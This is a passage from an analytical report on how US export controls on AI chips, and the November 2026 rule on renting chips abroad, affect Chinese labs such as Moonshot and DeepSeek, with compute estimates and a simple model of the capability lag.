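| Chip-hours | 6 million | 21 million |
| Chips needed at once | about 3,400 | about 4,800 |

The training chips are free for other work after 75 days, but the serving chips stay in use, and ten million users would need twice as many.

A lab can train with half the chips by taking twice as long, as long as the model still fits on them, but users won't accept a similar delay. A lab can put most of its chips into training before a launch, but millions of people may then arrive within days. Mint adds that a lab pays for training once and can recover the cost over the life of the model, but if each answer costs more than it earns, more users mean bigger losses.

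Whether a lab runs short of computing power for training or for serving users first still depends on the chips it has. A company with many H20s and no large cluster might have trouble with training first. It also depends on how the lab chooses to divide its chips between the two. Moonshot promised to dedicate all available computing resources to its current subscribers during the K3 pause. Taken literally, that would have stopped work on its next model, which seems unlikely. Some of the shortage that users notice probably comes from labs reserving chips for research.

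### Late releases at DeepSeek

DeepSeek planned to release R2, the successor to its reasoning model R1, in May 2025. Explanations for its absence have accumulated ever since.

The first report, in June 2025, came from The Information. techpartner.news' *DeepSeek R2 launch stalled as CEO baulks at progress* relayed its report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with the model's performance. Staff at Chinese cloud companies added that a shortage of Nvidia chips could slow adoption of R2 after its release, which is a problem with serving the model rather than finishing it. The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage* combined the two points and attributed the delay itself to the controls. In July, Mint cited another report by The Information that DeepSeek had held back a model to avoid the slow service K2 had suffered.

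In August the Financial Times gave a different cause. According to The Decoder's summary, Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training.

V4 finally came out in April 2026. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), attributes the delay to DeepSeek moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips and changing how it made decisions. DeepSeek had also suffered a serious training failure in mid-2025, while staff disagreed about the direction of training. ChinaTalk adds that the company had lost core researchers to competitors. According to The Edge Singapore, an account affiliated with Chinese state television called the delay a strategic choice, saying DeepSeek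 had spent months tuning its software for Huawei's Ascend chips instead of releasing models quickly.

The Financial Times, 36Kr and the state-affiliated account agree that the move to Huawei chips took time, but disagree about whether this was a setback or planned. The move is the most credible cause of the delay, and other labs seem to have had similar difficulties. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a report from an AI conference in Shanghai, describes adapting models to domestic chips as an extra engineering burden on companies already short of compute.

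US controls probably contributed to DeepSeek's delay, but through a decision made in China to switch to domestic chips. Chinese officials might have encouraged the switch even without the controls, because China had pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, well before the controls began. But if Nvidia's best chips had been freely available, the officials would have had a weaker case and DeepSeek would have found it easier to refuse.

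The intervals between releases give a rough check on these accounts. The table runs to July 2026 and leaves out smaller updates, such as the revision of R1 in late May 2025. "New" means the lab did the main training from scratch.

| Model | Release | Months since the previous model | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moonshot** | | | |
| K2 | July 2025 | – | New |
| K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4 | K2 |
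| K2.5 | January 2026 | 3 | K2 |
| K2.6 | April 2026 | 3 | Probably K2.5 |
| K3 | July 2026 | 3 | New |
| **DeepSeek** | | | |
| V3 | December 2024 | – | New |
| R1 | January 2025 | 1 | V3 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 7 | V3 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 3 | V3.1 |
| V4 | April 2026 | 5 | New |

Frequent releases are poor evidence that a lab has enough chips for large training runs. Moonshot has released a model every three or four months without an obvious gap, but most of these models build on an earlier one, and the later stages of training take fewer chips than the main run. Moonshot's two models trained from scratch were a year apart, and DeepSeek's were 16 months apart.

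The long wait for DeepSeek's V4 isn't good evidence of a shortage either. DeepSeek and Moonshot worked under the same US rules, and both appear to have used Blackwell chips for their newest models, so the rules alone can't explain why DeepSeek took four months longer. Its attempt to train on Huawei chips or the loss of researchers might explain the delay.

### Smaller models and missing experiments

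The most detailed statement by a lab leader comes from unauthenticated minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors, which Zhang described in July 2026 in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, Liang said that differences in computing power explained all the differences in talent, models and applications between China and the United States. DeepSeek reportedly had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most delivered in the previous two months. If those deliveries came in the spring, they would help explain the price cut for V4-Pro.

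Liang also reportedly said that the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, roughly ten times as many as China's best, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute. American labs don't publish such numbers, so the 800 billion is hard to check. K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, has since narrowed the supposed gap to about eight times.

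The claim about money looks doubtful. If DeepSeek trained a model with 800 billion active parameters on 31 trillion tokens, as many as K2.5 saw, it would need

6 × 800 billion × 31 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is about 105 million GPU-hours on H800s running at 40% of their peak speed. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, the run would cost between $160 million and $310 million, and DeepSeek had just raised more than $7 billion. Even if the final run were only 12% of research spending, as at Z.ai, the total would be at most about $2.5 billion. Liang may have had far more training data or reinforcement learning in mind, or his point may have been recorded inaccurately in the minutes.

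DeepSeek would have more trouble finding the chips for such a model than paying for it. The same run would occupy all 20,000 chips for about seven months and leave none for users or experiments.

The Low Down (2026), a newsletter on Asian business, published extracts from an unconfirmed transcript of the meeting. In them, Liang says that exploratory research, such as the search for ways to let models keep learning after training, needs ideas and very few chips. He also says that DeepSeek needs high-quality labelled data for the later stages of training, and that neither money nor chips would remove this bottleneck quickly. About half the company's core researchers were working on it. These remarks suggest that chips are not the only constraint, and that a shortage of them hinders large-scale tests of ideas more than the search for new ones.

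In one concrete case, DeepSeek put off training V4 to generate images and other media, mainly because it lacked computing power and cash, according to 36Kr. Release dates and benchmark scores would not show this kind of loss. But DeepSeek was also short of cash, so it might have had to postpone the work even with unrestricted access to chips.

The spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public shows that their research budgets were much smaller than OpenAI's, but it can't show whether the two companies would have bought more chips if the US government had let them.

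Lab leaders have reasons to exaggerate a shortage. They can blame it, rather than their staff, for falling behind, and they can cite it when asking investors for more money, the state for help, or Beijing for permission to import Nvidia chips. Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot, said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that the company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency, according to Fortune. That may well be true, but it also helps promote a startup that sells itself on efficiency.

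Some of Liang's statements are more credible because they went against his interest. According to the minutes, he told potential investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, far more than the 3 to 6 months given in its V4 paper. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek later suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. His reaction suggests that he had not meant them for the public, though it doesn't prove that the minutes are accurate.

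Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. He, too, had little to gain by sounding pessimistic, because his company had only just gone public. GovConWire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China’s AI Push* (2026) repeats the remark from the Wall Street Journal in a discussion of chip shortages, but the words it quotes don't mention chips.

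Chinese executives who want to buy more American chips also have some reason not to complain publicly about a shortage of computing power. The Asia Society article cites such complaints as a reason for Washington to tighten the controls.

K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the strongest evidence that the chip shortage has not severely limited model size. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion. Total parameter counts overstate the achievement, however, because K3 uses less than 4% of its parameters for each token.

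Moonshot also seems to have built K3 with chips that the controls were meant to keep from it, so K3 shows what a lab can do when it gets restricted chips anyway. The company wants its next model, K4, to be significantly larger, and two people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips to prepare for K4. If it can't get them, K4 may be the first Kimi model whose size or release date visibly depends on the chip supply.

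## How much of the remaining lag is due to the controls?

The controls probably account for part of the lag, perhaps two or three months of a seven-month gap. That estimate depends on how much computing power Chinese labs would have had without the controls, which nobody can observe. Researchers can roughly estimate how far a shortage of compute should set a lab back. They disagree much more about how much of the shortage the controls caused and whether their main effect is still to come.

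### The missing comparison

Directly measuring how much of the remaining lag is due to the controls would require comparing China with an otherwise identical China that could buy any chip, and the available substitutes for that comparison are poor.

Comparing China before and after the controls doesn't work well, because the country was already behind. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The gap was probably widest early in that period, when the first controls were still new and Nvidia could sell H800s to China for much of 2023, so most of that early gap must have had other causes. The lag then shrank while the US tightened the rules, but Chinese labs might have caught up sooner without them.

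Comparing China with another country doesn't isolate the effect of the controls much better. Mistral AI, a French company, faces no US chip ban, yet Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes it as relatively short of compute. So a lab can lack chips because it lacks money. But France has no equivalent of Alibaba or ByteDance, so Mistral is a poor guide to what those companies would have spent without the controls.

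### Other reasons to be behind

In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution blamed the compute shortage at Chinese labs on both export controls and limited capital. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Chris McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, thinks the Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they can't get the chips. That is plausible for Alibaba and ByteDance, which have other profitable businesses, but less so for a startup like Moonshot.

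American labs also have an advantage in hiring. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated AI researchers at US institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at US institutions. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Qian puts pay at Chinese labs at roughly an eighth of the American level. Epoch AI finds a smaller pay gap for junior researchers, who earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs.

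Data is a less obvious handicap. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, so labs in both countries do their early training on largely the same, mostly Western, web data. Later stages need specialised data, and Qian thinks the Chinese industry that supplies it is at a very early stage. This fits Liang Wenfeng's reported remark that neither money nor chips would quickly solve DeepSeek's shortage of labelled data.

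McGuire, by contrast, believes China equals or surpasses the United States in everything AI needs except computing power. If he is right, a shortage of computing power explains the whole lag. Qian's figures on pay and staff make that hard to accept.

Chinese labs also started later. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, reasoning models and the scaling laws that relate compute to performance, while many Chinese labs began by adapting Llama. This late start may explain much of the wide gap in the early years, but the disadvantage should fade as the labs gain experience.

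Followers also benefit from knowing that a method works, because they can skip many of the experiments that led to it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* found that open developers matched the first closed model of each generation in half the time they had needed for the previous generation. But Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model. A lab that only copied would therefore trail by about that long even with plenty of chips.

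The lag can't be divided into fixed shares for each of these causes, because the controls affect some of them. Qian notes that a shortage of compute makes Chinese labs less attractive to researchers because they have less freedom to try out ideas. A lab without enough compute to serve its customers also earns less, so it has less to spend on staff and chips.

### A simple model of the lag

Suppose a model's ability depends only on effective compute, which grows by a factor of G each year in both countries, and that China always has 1/k of the American level. China reaches today's American level when its effective compute has grown k-fold. If that takes L years, then

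G^L = k, so L = ln k / ln G.

McGuire puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018. With round figures of 5 for compute and 3 for better algorithms, G is 15. If the United States has ten times China's effective compute,

L = ln 10 / ln 15 = 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years ≈ 10 months.

The same calculation can also convert a lag into a compute ratio. A lag of four months implies that the United States has about 2.5 times China's effective compute, and a lag of seven months implies 4.9 times.

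Extra chips shorten the lag less than one might expect. Doubling China's compute reduces it by ln 2 / ln 15 years, or about three months, whatever the starting point. Faster progress also shortens the lag in months, because China needs less time to grow k-fold:

| US compute relative to China's (k) | Lag if G = 15 | Lag if G = 30 | Lag if G = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.1 months | 3.2 months | 2.5 months |
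| 5 | 7.1 months | 5.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 10 | 10.2 months | 8.1 months | 6.3 months |
| 16 | 12.3 months | 9.8 months | 7.6 months |

At G = 30, lags of four and seven months imply ratios of 3.1 and 7.3.

Higher values of G are worth considering because a follower needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached, and the compute required for that may fall much faster than threefold a year. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives the highest estimate. One participant in the discussion found a 16- to 26-fold annual fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score reasonable, if perhaps slightly high, but thought it overstated real progress in catching up. The same participant thought threefold was too low. Multiplying 16 by the fivefold growth in compute gives the 80 in the last column.

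Estimates of k differ at least as much. Just Security, a law and policy site, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. That makes k 5.3, and at G = 15 the formula gives a lag of 7.4 months, close to the average that Epoch measured. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly 16 and says researchers would expect a lag of about 13 months from computing power alone. The formula gives the same answer with McGuire's figures of 4.2 for compute and 3 for algorithms.

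The Federal Reserve's ratio of US to Chinese compute explains the whole lag, but a ratio of 16 predicts a lag about twice as long as the actual one, in which case something else must be helping Chinese labs. National totals may also be the wrong measure, since individual labs train the models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

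### From less compute to the effect of the controls

Even a perfect estimate of k would give only the effect of having less compute. China would probably have less than the United States without any controls. If the ratio in that case were k₀, the controls would account for

share of the lag = 1 − ln k₀ / ln k.

G cancels out, so people who disagree about the speed of AI progress can still agree on the share. Taking the Federal Reserve's ratio of 5.3 and G = 15 for the months:

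| Ratio without controls (k₀) | Lag without controls | Lag due to the controls | Share of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal compute) | none | 7.4 months | all |
| 2 | 3.1 months | 4.3 months | 58% |
| 3 | 4.9 months | 2.5 months | 34% |
| 4 | 6.1 months | 1.2 months | 17% |

Nvidia's past sales are a rough guide to k₀. Before the controls, the company earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. If Chinese buyers had kept a similar share of the world's AI compute, and the United States had 70%, k₀ would be about 3 and the controls would account for about a third of the lag.

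McGuire would expect more. In the CFR podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he told the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby that without the controls China would have used state subsidies to build some of the world's largest data centres. China has subsidised other industries in this way, so a ratio of 2 is possible. But the state would have had to start early, and the controls came a month before ChatGPT, when few people outside the labs believed that so much computing power would matter.

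### Where the model goes wrong

Distillation gives Chinese labs some of the benefit of American compute without the chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that it closes about half the gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to having four times as many chips. In the formula, halving the lag means taking the square root of the ratio k, so 16 becomes 4. Subtracting the measured lag from the predicted lag would give the same result, but the difference would also include every other advantage the formula leaves out, such as methods copied from published papers.

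There is little direct evidence on distillation. Epoch AI examined versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On the science test GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, the 32-billion-parameter student 62.1% and the 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8%. To reach their scores, the students needed several times less early training than ordinary models on GPQA and over a hundred times less on a mathematics test. This difference suggests that distillation helps much more with some skills than others. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

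Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that people have oversold distillation from the leading models. He thinks it is a very good way to get a model started on reasoning but far from the main reason for Chinese progress. In contrast, America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a steady lag of a few months looks like a cycle of copying and release, and that without copying, the American lead might be far larger. But the formula also gives a steady lag without any copying, if the compute ratio and the pace of progress stay the same.

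If distillation is as valuable as the Institute for Progress estimates, the controls may have had a larger effect than the remaining lag suggests. Suppose the controls raised the ratio from 3 to 16. At G = 15, that would add about seven months to the lag, and distillation would then remove about six. An observer would see a modest lag and might conclude that the controls had little effect.

The model also fits sudden breakthroughs poorly. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1, whose preview came out four months earlier. If algorithms improve threefold a year, four months of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of about seven unexplained. R1 didn't fully match o1, and the figure for o1 is speculative, but DeepSeek probably also benefited from knowing that OpenAI's approach worked.

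The measured lag may be too short because it leaves out unreleased American models. If American labs have models three months ahead of those they release, and Chinese labs do not, then a measured lag of seven months is really ten. At G = 15, the implied ratio rises from 4.9 to about 9.5.

### Old chips and delayed effects

A chip rule affects models only after some time, because labs keep the chips they already have. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that DeepSeek used H800s, which complied with the rules when Nvidia sold them. *DeepSeek R1*, the usual example of a model that beat the controls, showed that a lab could do well with the slower links required by the 2022 rules, but it did not test the 2023 rules, which banned the H800.

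The later models also don't show how a lab would fare once its old chips were no longer enough and it couldn't get new ones. Moonshot says it used H800s again for K2.5, and training of K3 and DeepSeek V4 probably began on Blackwells.

McGuire told Mallaby that the designers of the controls always expected them to work gradually, like "boiling the frog". In 2025 a lab could still build a good model with relatively few chips, but the number needed keeps growing. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, says OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and that experts think a training run could take millions by 2030. A stock of old chips that is large enough one year may be far too small two years later.

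Unequal growth in the formula shows how slow the effect could be. Suppose American compute grows fivefold a year and Chinese compute threefold, while algorithms improve threefold in both countries. The measured lag then grows each year by

ln (15 / 9) / ln 15 = 0.19 years ≈ 2.3 months.

If the ratio starts at 5, the lag would rise from 7.1 months to 9.4 after one year and 11.7 after two. The first year's increase of 2.3 months could easily go unnoticed, because testers' estimates already differ by more than that.

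Measured lags would also understate how long China needs to catch up. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. In this example the first is 7.1 months and the second is 8.8 months, because China is progressing more slowly.

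If Chinese labs had added no compute, the lag would have grown by about seven months a year. Instead it has shown no clear trend since early 2025. Epoch AI guesses that the capability gap hasn't changed much because the overall compute gap hasn't either. If that's right, legal purchases, smuggling and rented data centres have kept Chinese compute growing nearly as fast as American compute. The delayed effect may be real, but until late 2026 Chinese labs had too many ways around the controls for it to show.

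Supporters can also use the delay to explain away any lack of results, so their argument can be tested only if they give a date by which results should appear. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and could widen as American companies finish data centres with millions of chips. It also gives another reason for a delayed effect. Labs with more chips can run more AI systems to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

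At least one forecast that the gap would close was wrong. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, published in May 2025, predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year while the United States kept its advantage in total compute. In December, DeepSeek V3.2 was still about seven points behind GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's index.

There were weak signs of a wider gap in late November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months, a figure that assumed American labs would succeed in restricting distillation. It also reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 points to 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, but the firm had just changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' relative scores.

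### The arguments for and against

In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), Chris Miller, who wrote the book *Chip War*, concluded that the restrictions on AI chips had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. But he thinks the controls have badly hurt Chinese chipmaking. Without them, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool for printing the most advanced chips, in 2019. It would probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC.

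Miller judges the controls' effect on chipmaking by comparing China with what it would have been without them, but he judges their effect on models by comparing Chinese labs with American ones, mostly on public benchmarks. If SMIC had become a close rival to TSMC without the controls, Chinese labs would have had far more chips, and their models might have been better than they are. His evidence on models shows that the controls didn't keep Chinese labs from being competitive, but it doesn't show that the controls made no difference.

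McGuire's case for the controls is mainly about what they could do if they worked. He calculates that, even on assumptions favourable to Huawei, the company would produce only 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If China had only Huawei's chips and the US had only Nvidia's, the ratio of US to Chinese computing power would rise from 20 to 50, and at G = 15 the lag would grow from 13 months to 17. He also estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically in a single year until at least 2028 or 2029.

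Asia Society judges the controls by the lower standard of whether they create friction for Chinese labs. By that standard, a lab having to use inferior chips or rent chips abroad is evidence of success, even if it still releases a good model. The chip shortage has made it harder for Chinese labs to serve users, which supports this view. But almost any inconvenience would count as friction.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that labs now improve models through better algorithms and designs as well as more computing power. It cites DeepSeek as a company that adapted to scarce hardware instead of being held back by it. Epoch AI replies that efficiency gains close the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. American labs can also adopt published Chinese methods and have more compute to test their own, and some methods save a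 larger share of compute in larger training runs. This is a good answer if the controls are meant to keep the US ahead, but not if they are meant to keep China below a fixed level of ability.

Chatham House also argues that demand for chips makes the controls hard to enforce. Supporters reply that enforcement can improve. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes more modestly that the Cold War controls on technology exports that the United States and its allies ran through CoCom delayed their targets' technological development but did not prevent them from acquiring the technology.

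Mallaby accepts that China may be three to six months behind but doubts that this matters, because companies and armies may differ by more than that in how quickly they put a new model to use. McGuire answered that if China is faster at using AI, the United States needs to be ahead in the technology just to keep up, and that better use of AI couldn't make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. In the formula at G = 15, an 18-month lead requires a compute ratio of 58, and a 24-month lead requires 225. Mallaby seems right about the current gap, and McGuire's answer depends on a much larger gap in computing power than any current estimate.

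Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argues that strict controls are justified only if superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at all intellectual tasks, is close. It claimed that progress had levelled off, so the United States was giving up the world's largest chip market for little benefit. Later evidence has weakened the claim that progress had levelled off. The top score on Epoch's index has kept rising by about 14 points a year, and within months the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. The commentary also said Z.ai had built GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips, whereas DePue found that the newest Z.ai model he could read had started on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

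The argument about cost doesn't depend on the claim about a plateau, but the chip shortage weakens it. 80,000 Hours notes that Amazon doesn't expect to have enough computing power for its customers this year or next. While the shortage lasts, other buyers will take the chips that Nvidia can't sell to China. American companies will lose more if supply catches up with demand, or if Chinese customers have permanently switched to other suppliers by then.

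Nvidia argues that it has lost the Chinese market because of the controls and that selling more chips would keep Chinese developers on American technology. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. McGuire's production figures are hard to reconcile with his claim, and Epoch AI notes that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia's chips. Huang benefits if Washington believes him. Anthropic says that a lack of compute is what limits Chinese labs, but it competes with those labs and benefits if Washington accepts that claim.

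### What would settle the question

Relaxing the H200 rules could have tested whether chips are the main constraint on Chinese developers. If they are, large sales should reduce the lag within a year or two, by about three months for each doubling of Chinese compute. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on 22 April 2026 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China because Beijing had not let companies buy them, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*.

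The restriction on remote access that took effect in November 2026 is a better test, because it affects some Chinese labs more than others. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on data centres abroad, while other developers use a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips in China. All these labs draw on the same national pool of talent and much the same data. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind DeepSeek in 2027, the chip rules are a likely cause. If all three keep their present pace, either chips matter less than supporters of the controls think or the labs have found another supply.

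Moonshot itself expects a large effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person with knowledge of the company's operations who said that the usual six months between major releases could become twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. K4 might then not appear until around the middle of 2027. Even if each new model were as close to the best American ones when released as before, the newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, which would add three months to the average lag.

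The experiment has a flaw, because American labs have been making distillation harder at the same time. The Business Times reports that better safeguards have slowed Moonshot and helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which missed its planned November release. Chan told VOA that the two measures should affect different stages of training. Restrictions on distillation should mainly slow the updates between major releases, while restrictions on computing should mainly slow the large training runs for new flagships. Late flagships alongside regular updates would therefore suggest that chips mattered more than distillation, while stalled updates with flagships on time would suggest the opposite. Operators that already provide covered services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, so the effect on flagships may not be visible before the second half of that year.

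Researchers would also need better figures for each lab's total compute, including what it rents. If American labs' compute advantage doubled and the lag stayed at seven months for two years, it would be hard to argue that a lack of compute kept Chinese labs behind.

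## If rented chips abroad are cut off, can Chinese chips replace them?

Chinese chips can do much of the work of answering users, but there is little evidence that they can train a leading language model. This difference became more important on 19 November 2026, when a BIS rule began restricting Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. The quickest substitute may be another American chip, the H200, which the US government is willing to license for China but the Chinese government has been slow to let in.

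### What the November rule restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule aims to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing limits on chip exports. It does this by controlling the supply of hardware. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or in 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A subsidiary elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS decides applications case by case.

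Under US export law, sellers "know" something if they are aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS now expects chip sellers to find out how a data centre screens its customers. If the data centre can't or won't explain, BIS presumes that the seller knew about any restricted use.

Data-centre operators are liable too. Suppose an operator in Malaysia bought its chips legally to serve European customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese lab. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips never moved.

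A second requirement is based on location rather than customer. Sellers need a licence for any shipment of the covered chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved companies.

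The rule also applies to existing contracts. A data centre that already provides a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue, and applying by then is not enough. BIS didn't define "significant volume", but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably had the 12 million threshold in mind.

One exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for users. The system must do nothing else, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips abroad to choose TikTok videos, but it couldn't use the exemption to train a chatbot.

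Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence for chips "for" a Chinese company, and BIS argues that the requirement has always covered data centres where such a company used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. If BIS is right, the companies that supplied or ran the chips broke the rules in some rentals that looked legal, possibly including Moonshot's in Thailand. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claim contestable.

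BIS's authority to regulate rentals at all is uncertain. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to cloud services, and WilmerHale points out that BIS apparently thought it needed the bill. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it hasn't become law.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

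An H100 has a TPP (trillions of operations per second times their bit length) of about 15,832, so the limit equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

In newer hardware, the limit equals 334 B200s or five racks of 72 GB200s, according to a National Law Review (2026) article. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much.

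The table compares the limit with some training clusters. The comparison is based on the article's figure of 36,000 TPP per Blackwell chip and the assumption that GPT-4 was trained on Nvidia A100s, which have a TPP of about 5,000 each.

| Cluster | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| Kimi K3, DePue's best estimate | 2,000 to 3,000 GB200s | 72 to 108 million | 6 to 9 |
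| GPT-4 | about 25,000 A100s | 125 million | 10 |
| ByteDance in Malaysia, planned | 36,000 Blackwells | 1,300 million | 108 |

A lab that stayed just under the limit, with 757 H100s running at 35% of their peak speed, would need almost nine months for K2.5's training run. K3's would take 14 to 28 months, depending on how many tokens it was trained on. The limit is just as tight for serving users. If five million K3 users need 4,800 Blackwells, 333 Blackwells would serve about 350,000. A lab could still run small experiments on that many chips.

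The longer National Law Review article notes that the rule doesn't restrict a Chinese lab from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips haven't been exported. The rule does cover American companies' data centres abroad. Renting in America would be risky for the lab, because American authorities could find out about its training more easily than in Malaysia and could cut it off.

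### The first effects

For now, the rule seems to work almost as a ban. In the week after the rule's release, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times story that CNA reprinted as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The story cites three people with knowledge of the matter, who didn't know whether the halt was temporary. An executive at a cloud provider complained that the 90 days were running out and nobody knew how to apply for a licence.

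The halt affects a large market. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though that includes some sales to Taiwan and China. One project is already in trouble. Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, but some of Aolani's bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and ByteDance may drop the deal.

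Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that Chinese developers were worried but not yet depressed. He described the rule and the American measures against distillation together as a "total lockdown" in the short term (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, expected acute pressure on training large models. Jia Zijian, founder of an education technology company, had noticed little effect on firms like his, because few companies that build AI applications train their own models, and those that do can manage without the best chips.

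On 17 November, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The ministry said the rule went against understandings between the two countries' leaders, whose trade truce was due to expire in January. Washington could soften the rule as part of a deal, which gives Chinese labs a reason to wait before rebuilding their software for other chips.

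### What could blunt the rule

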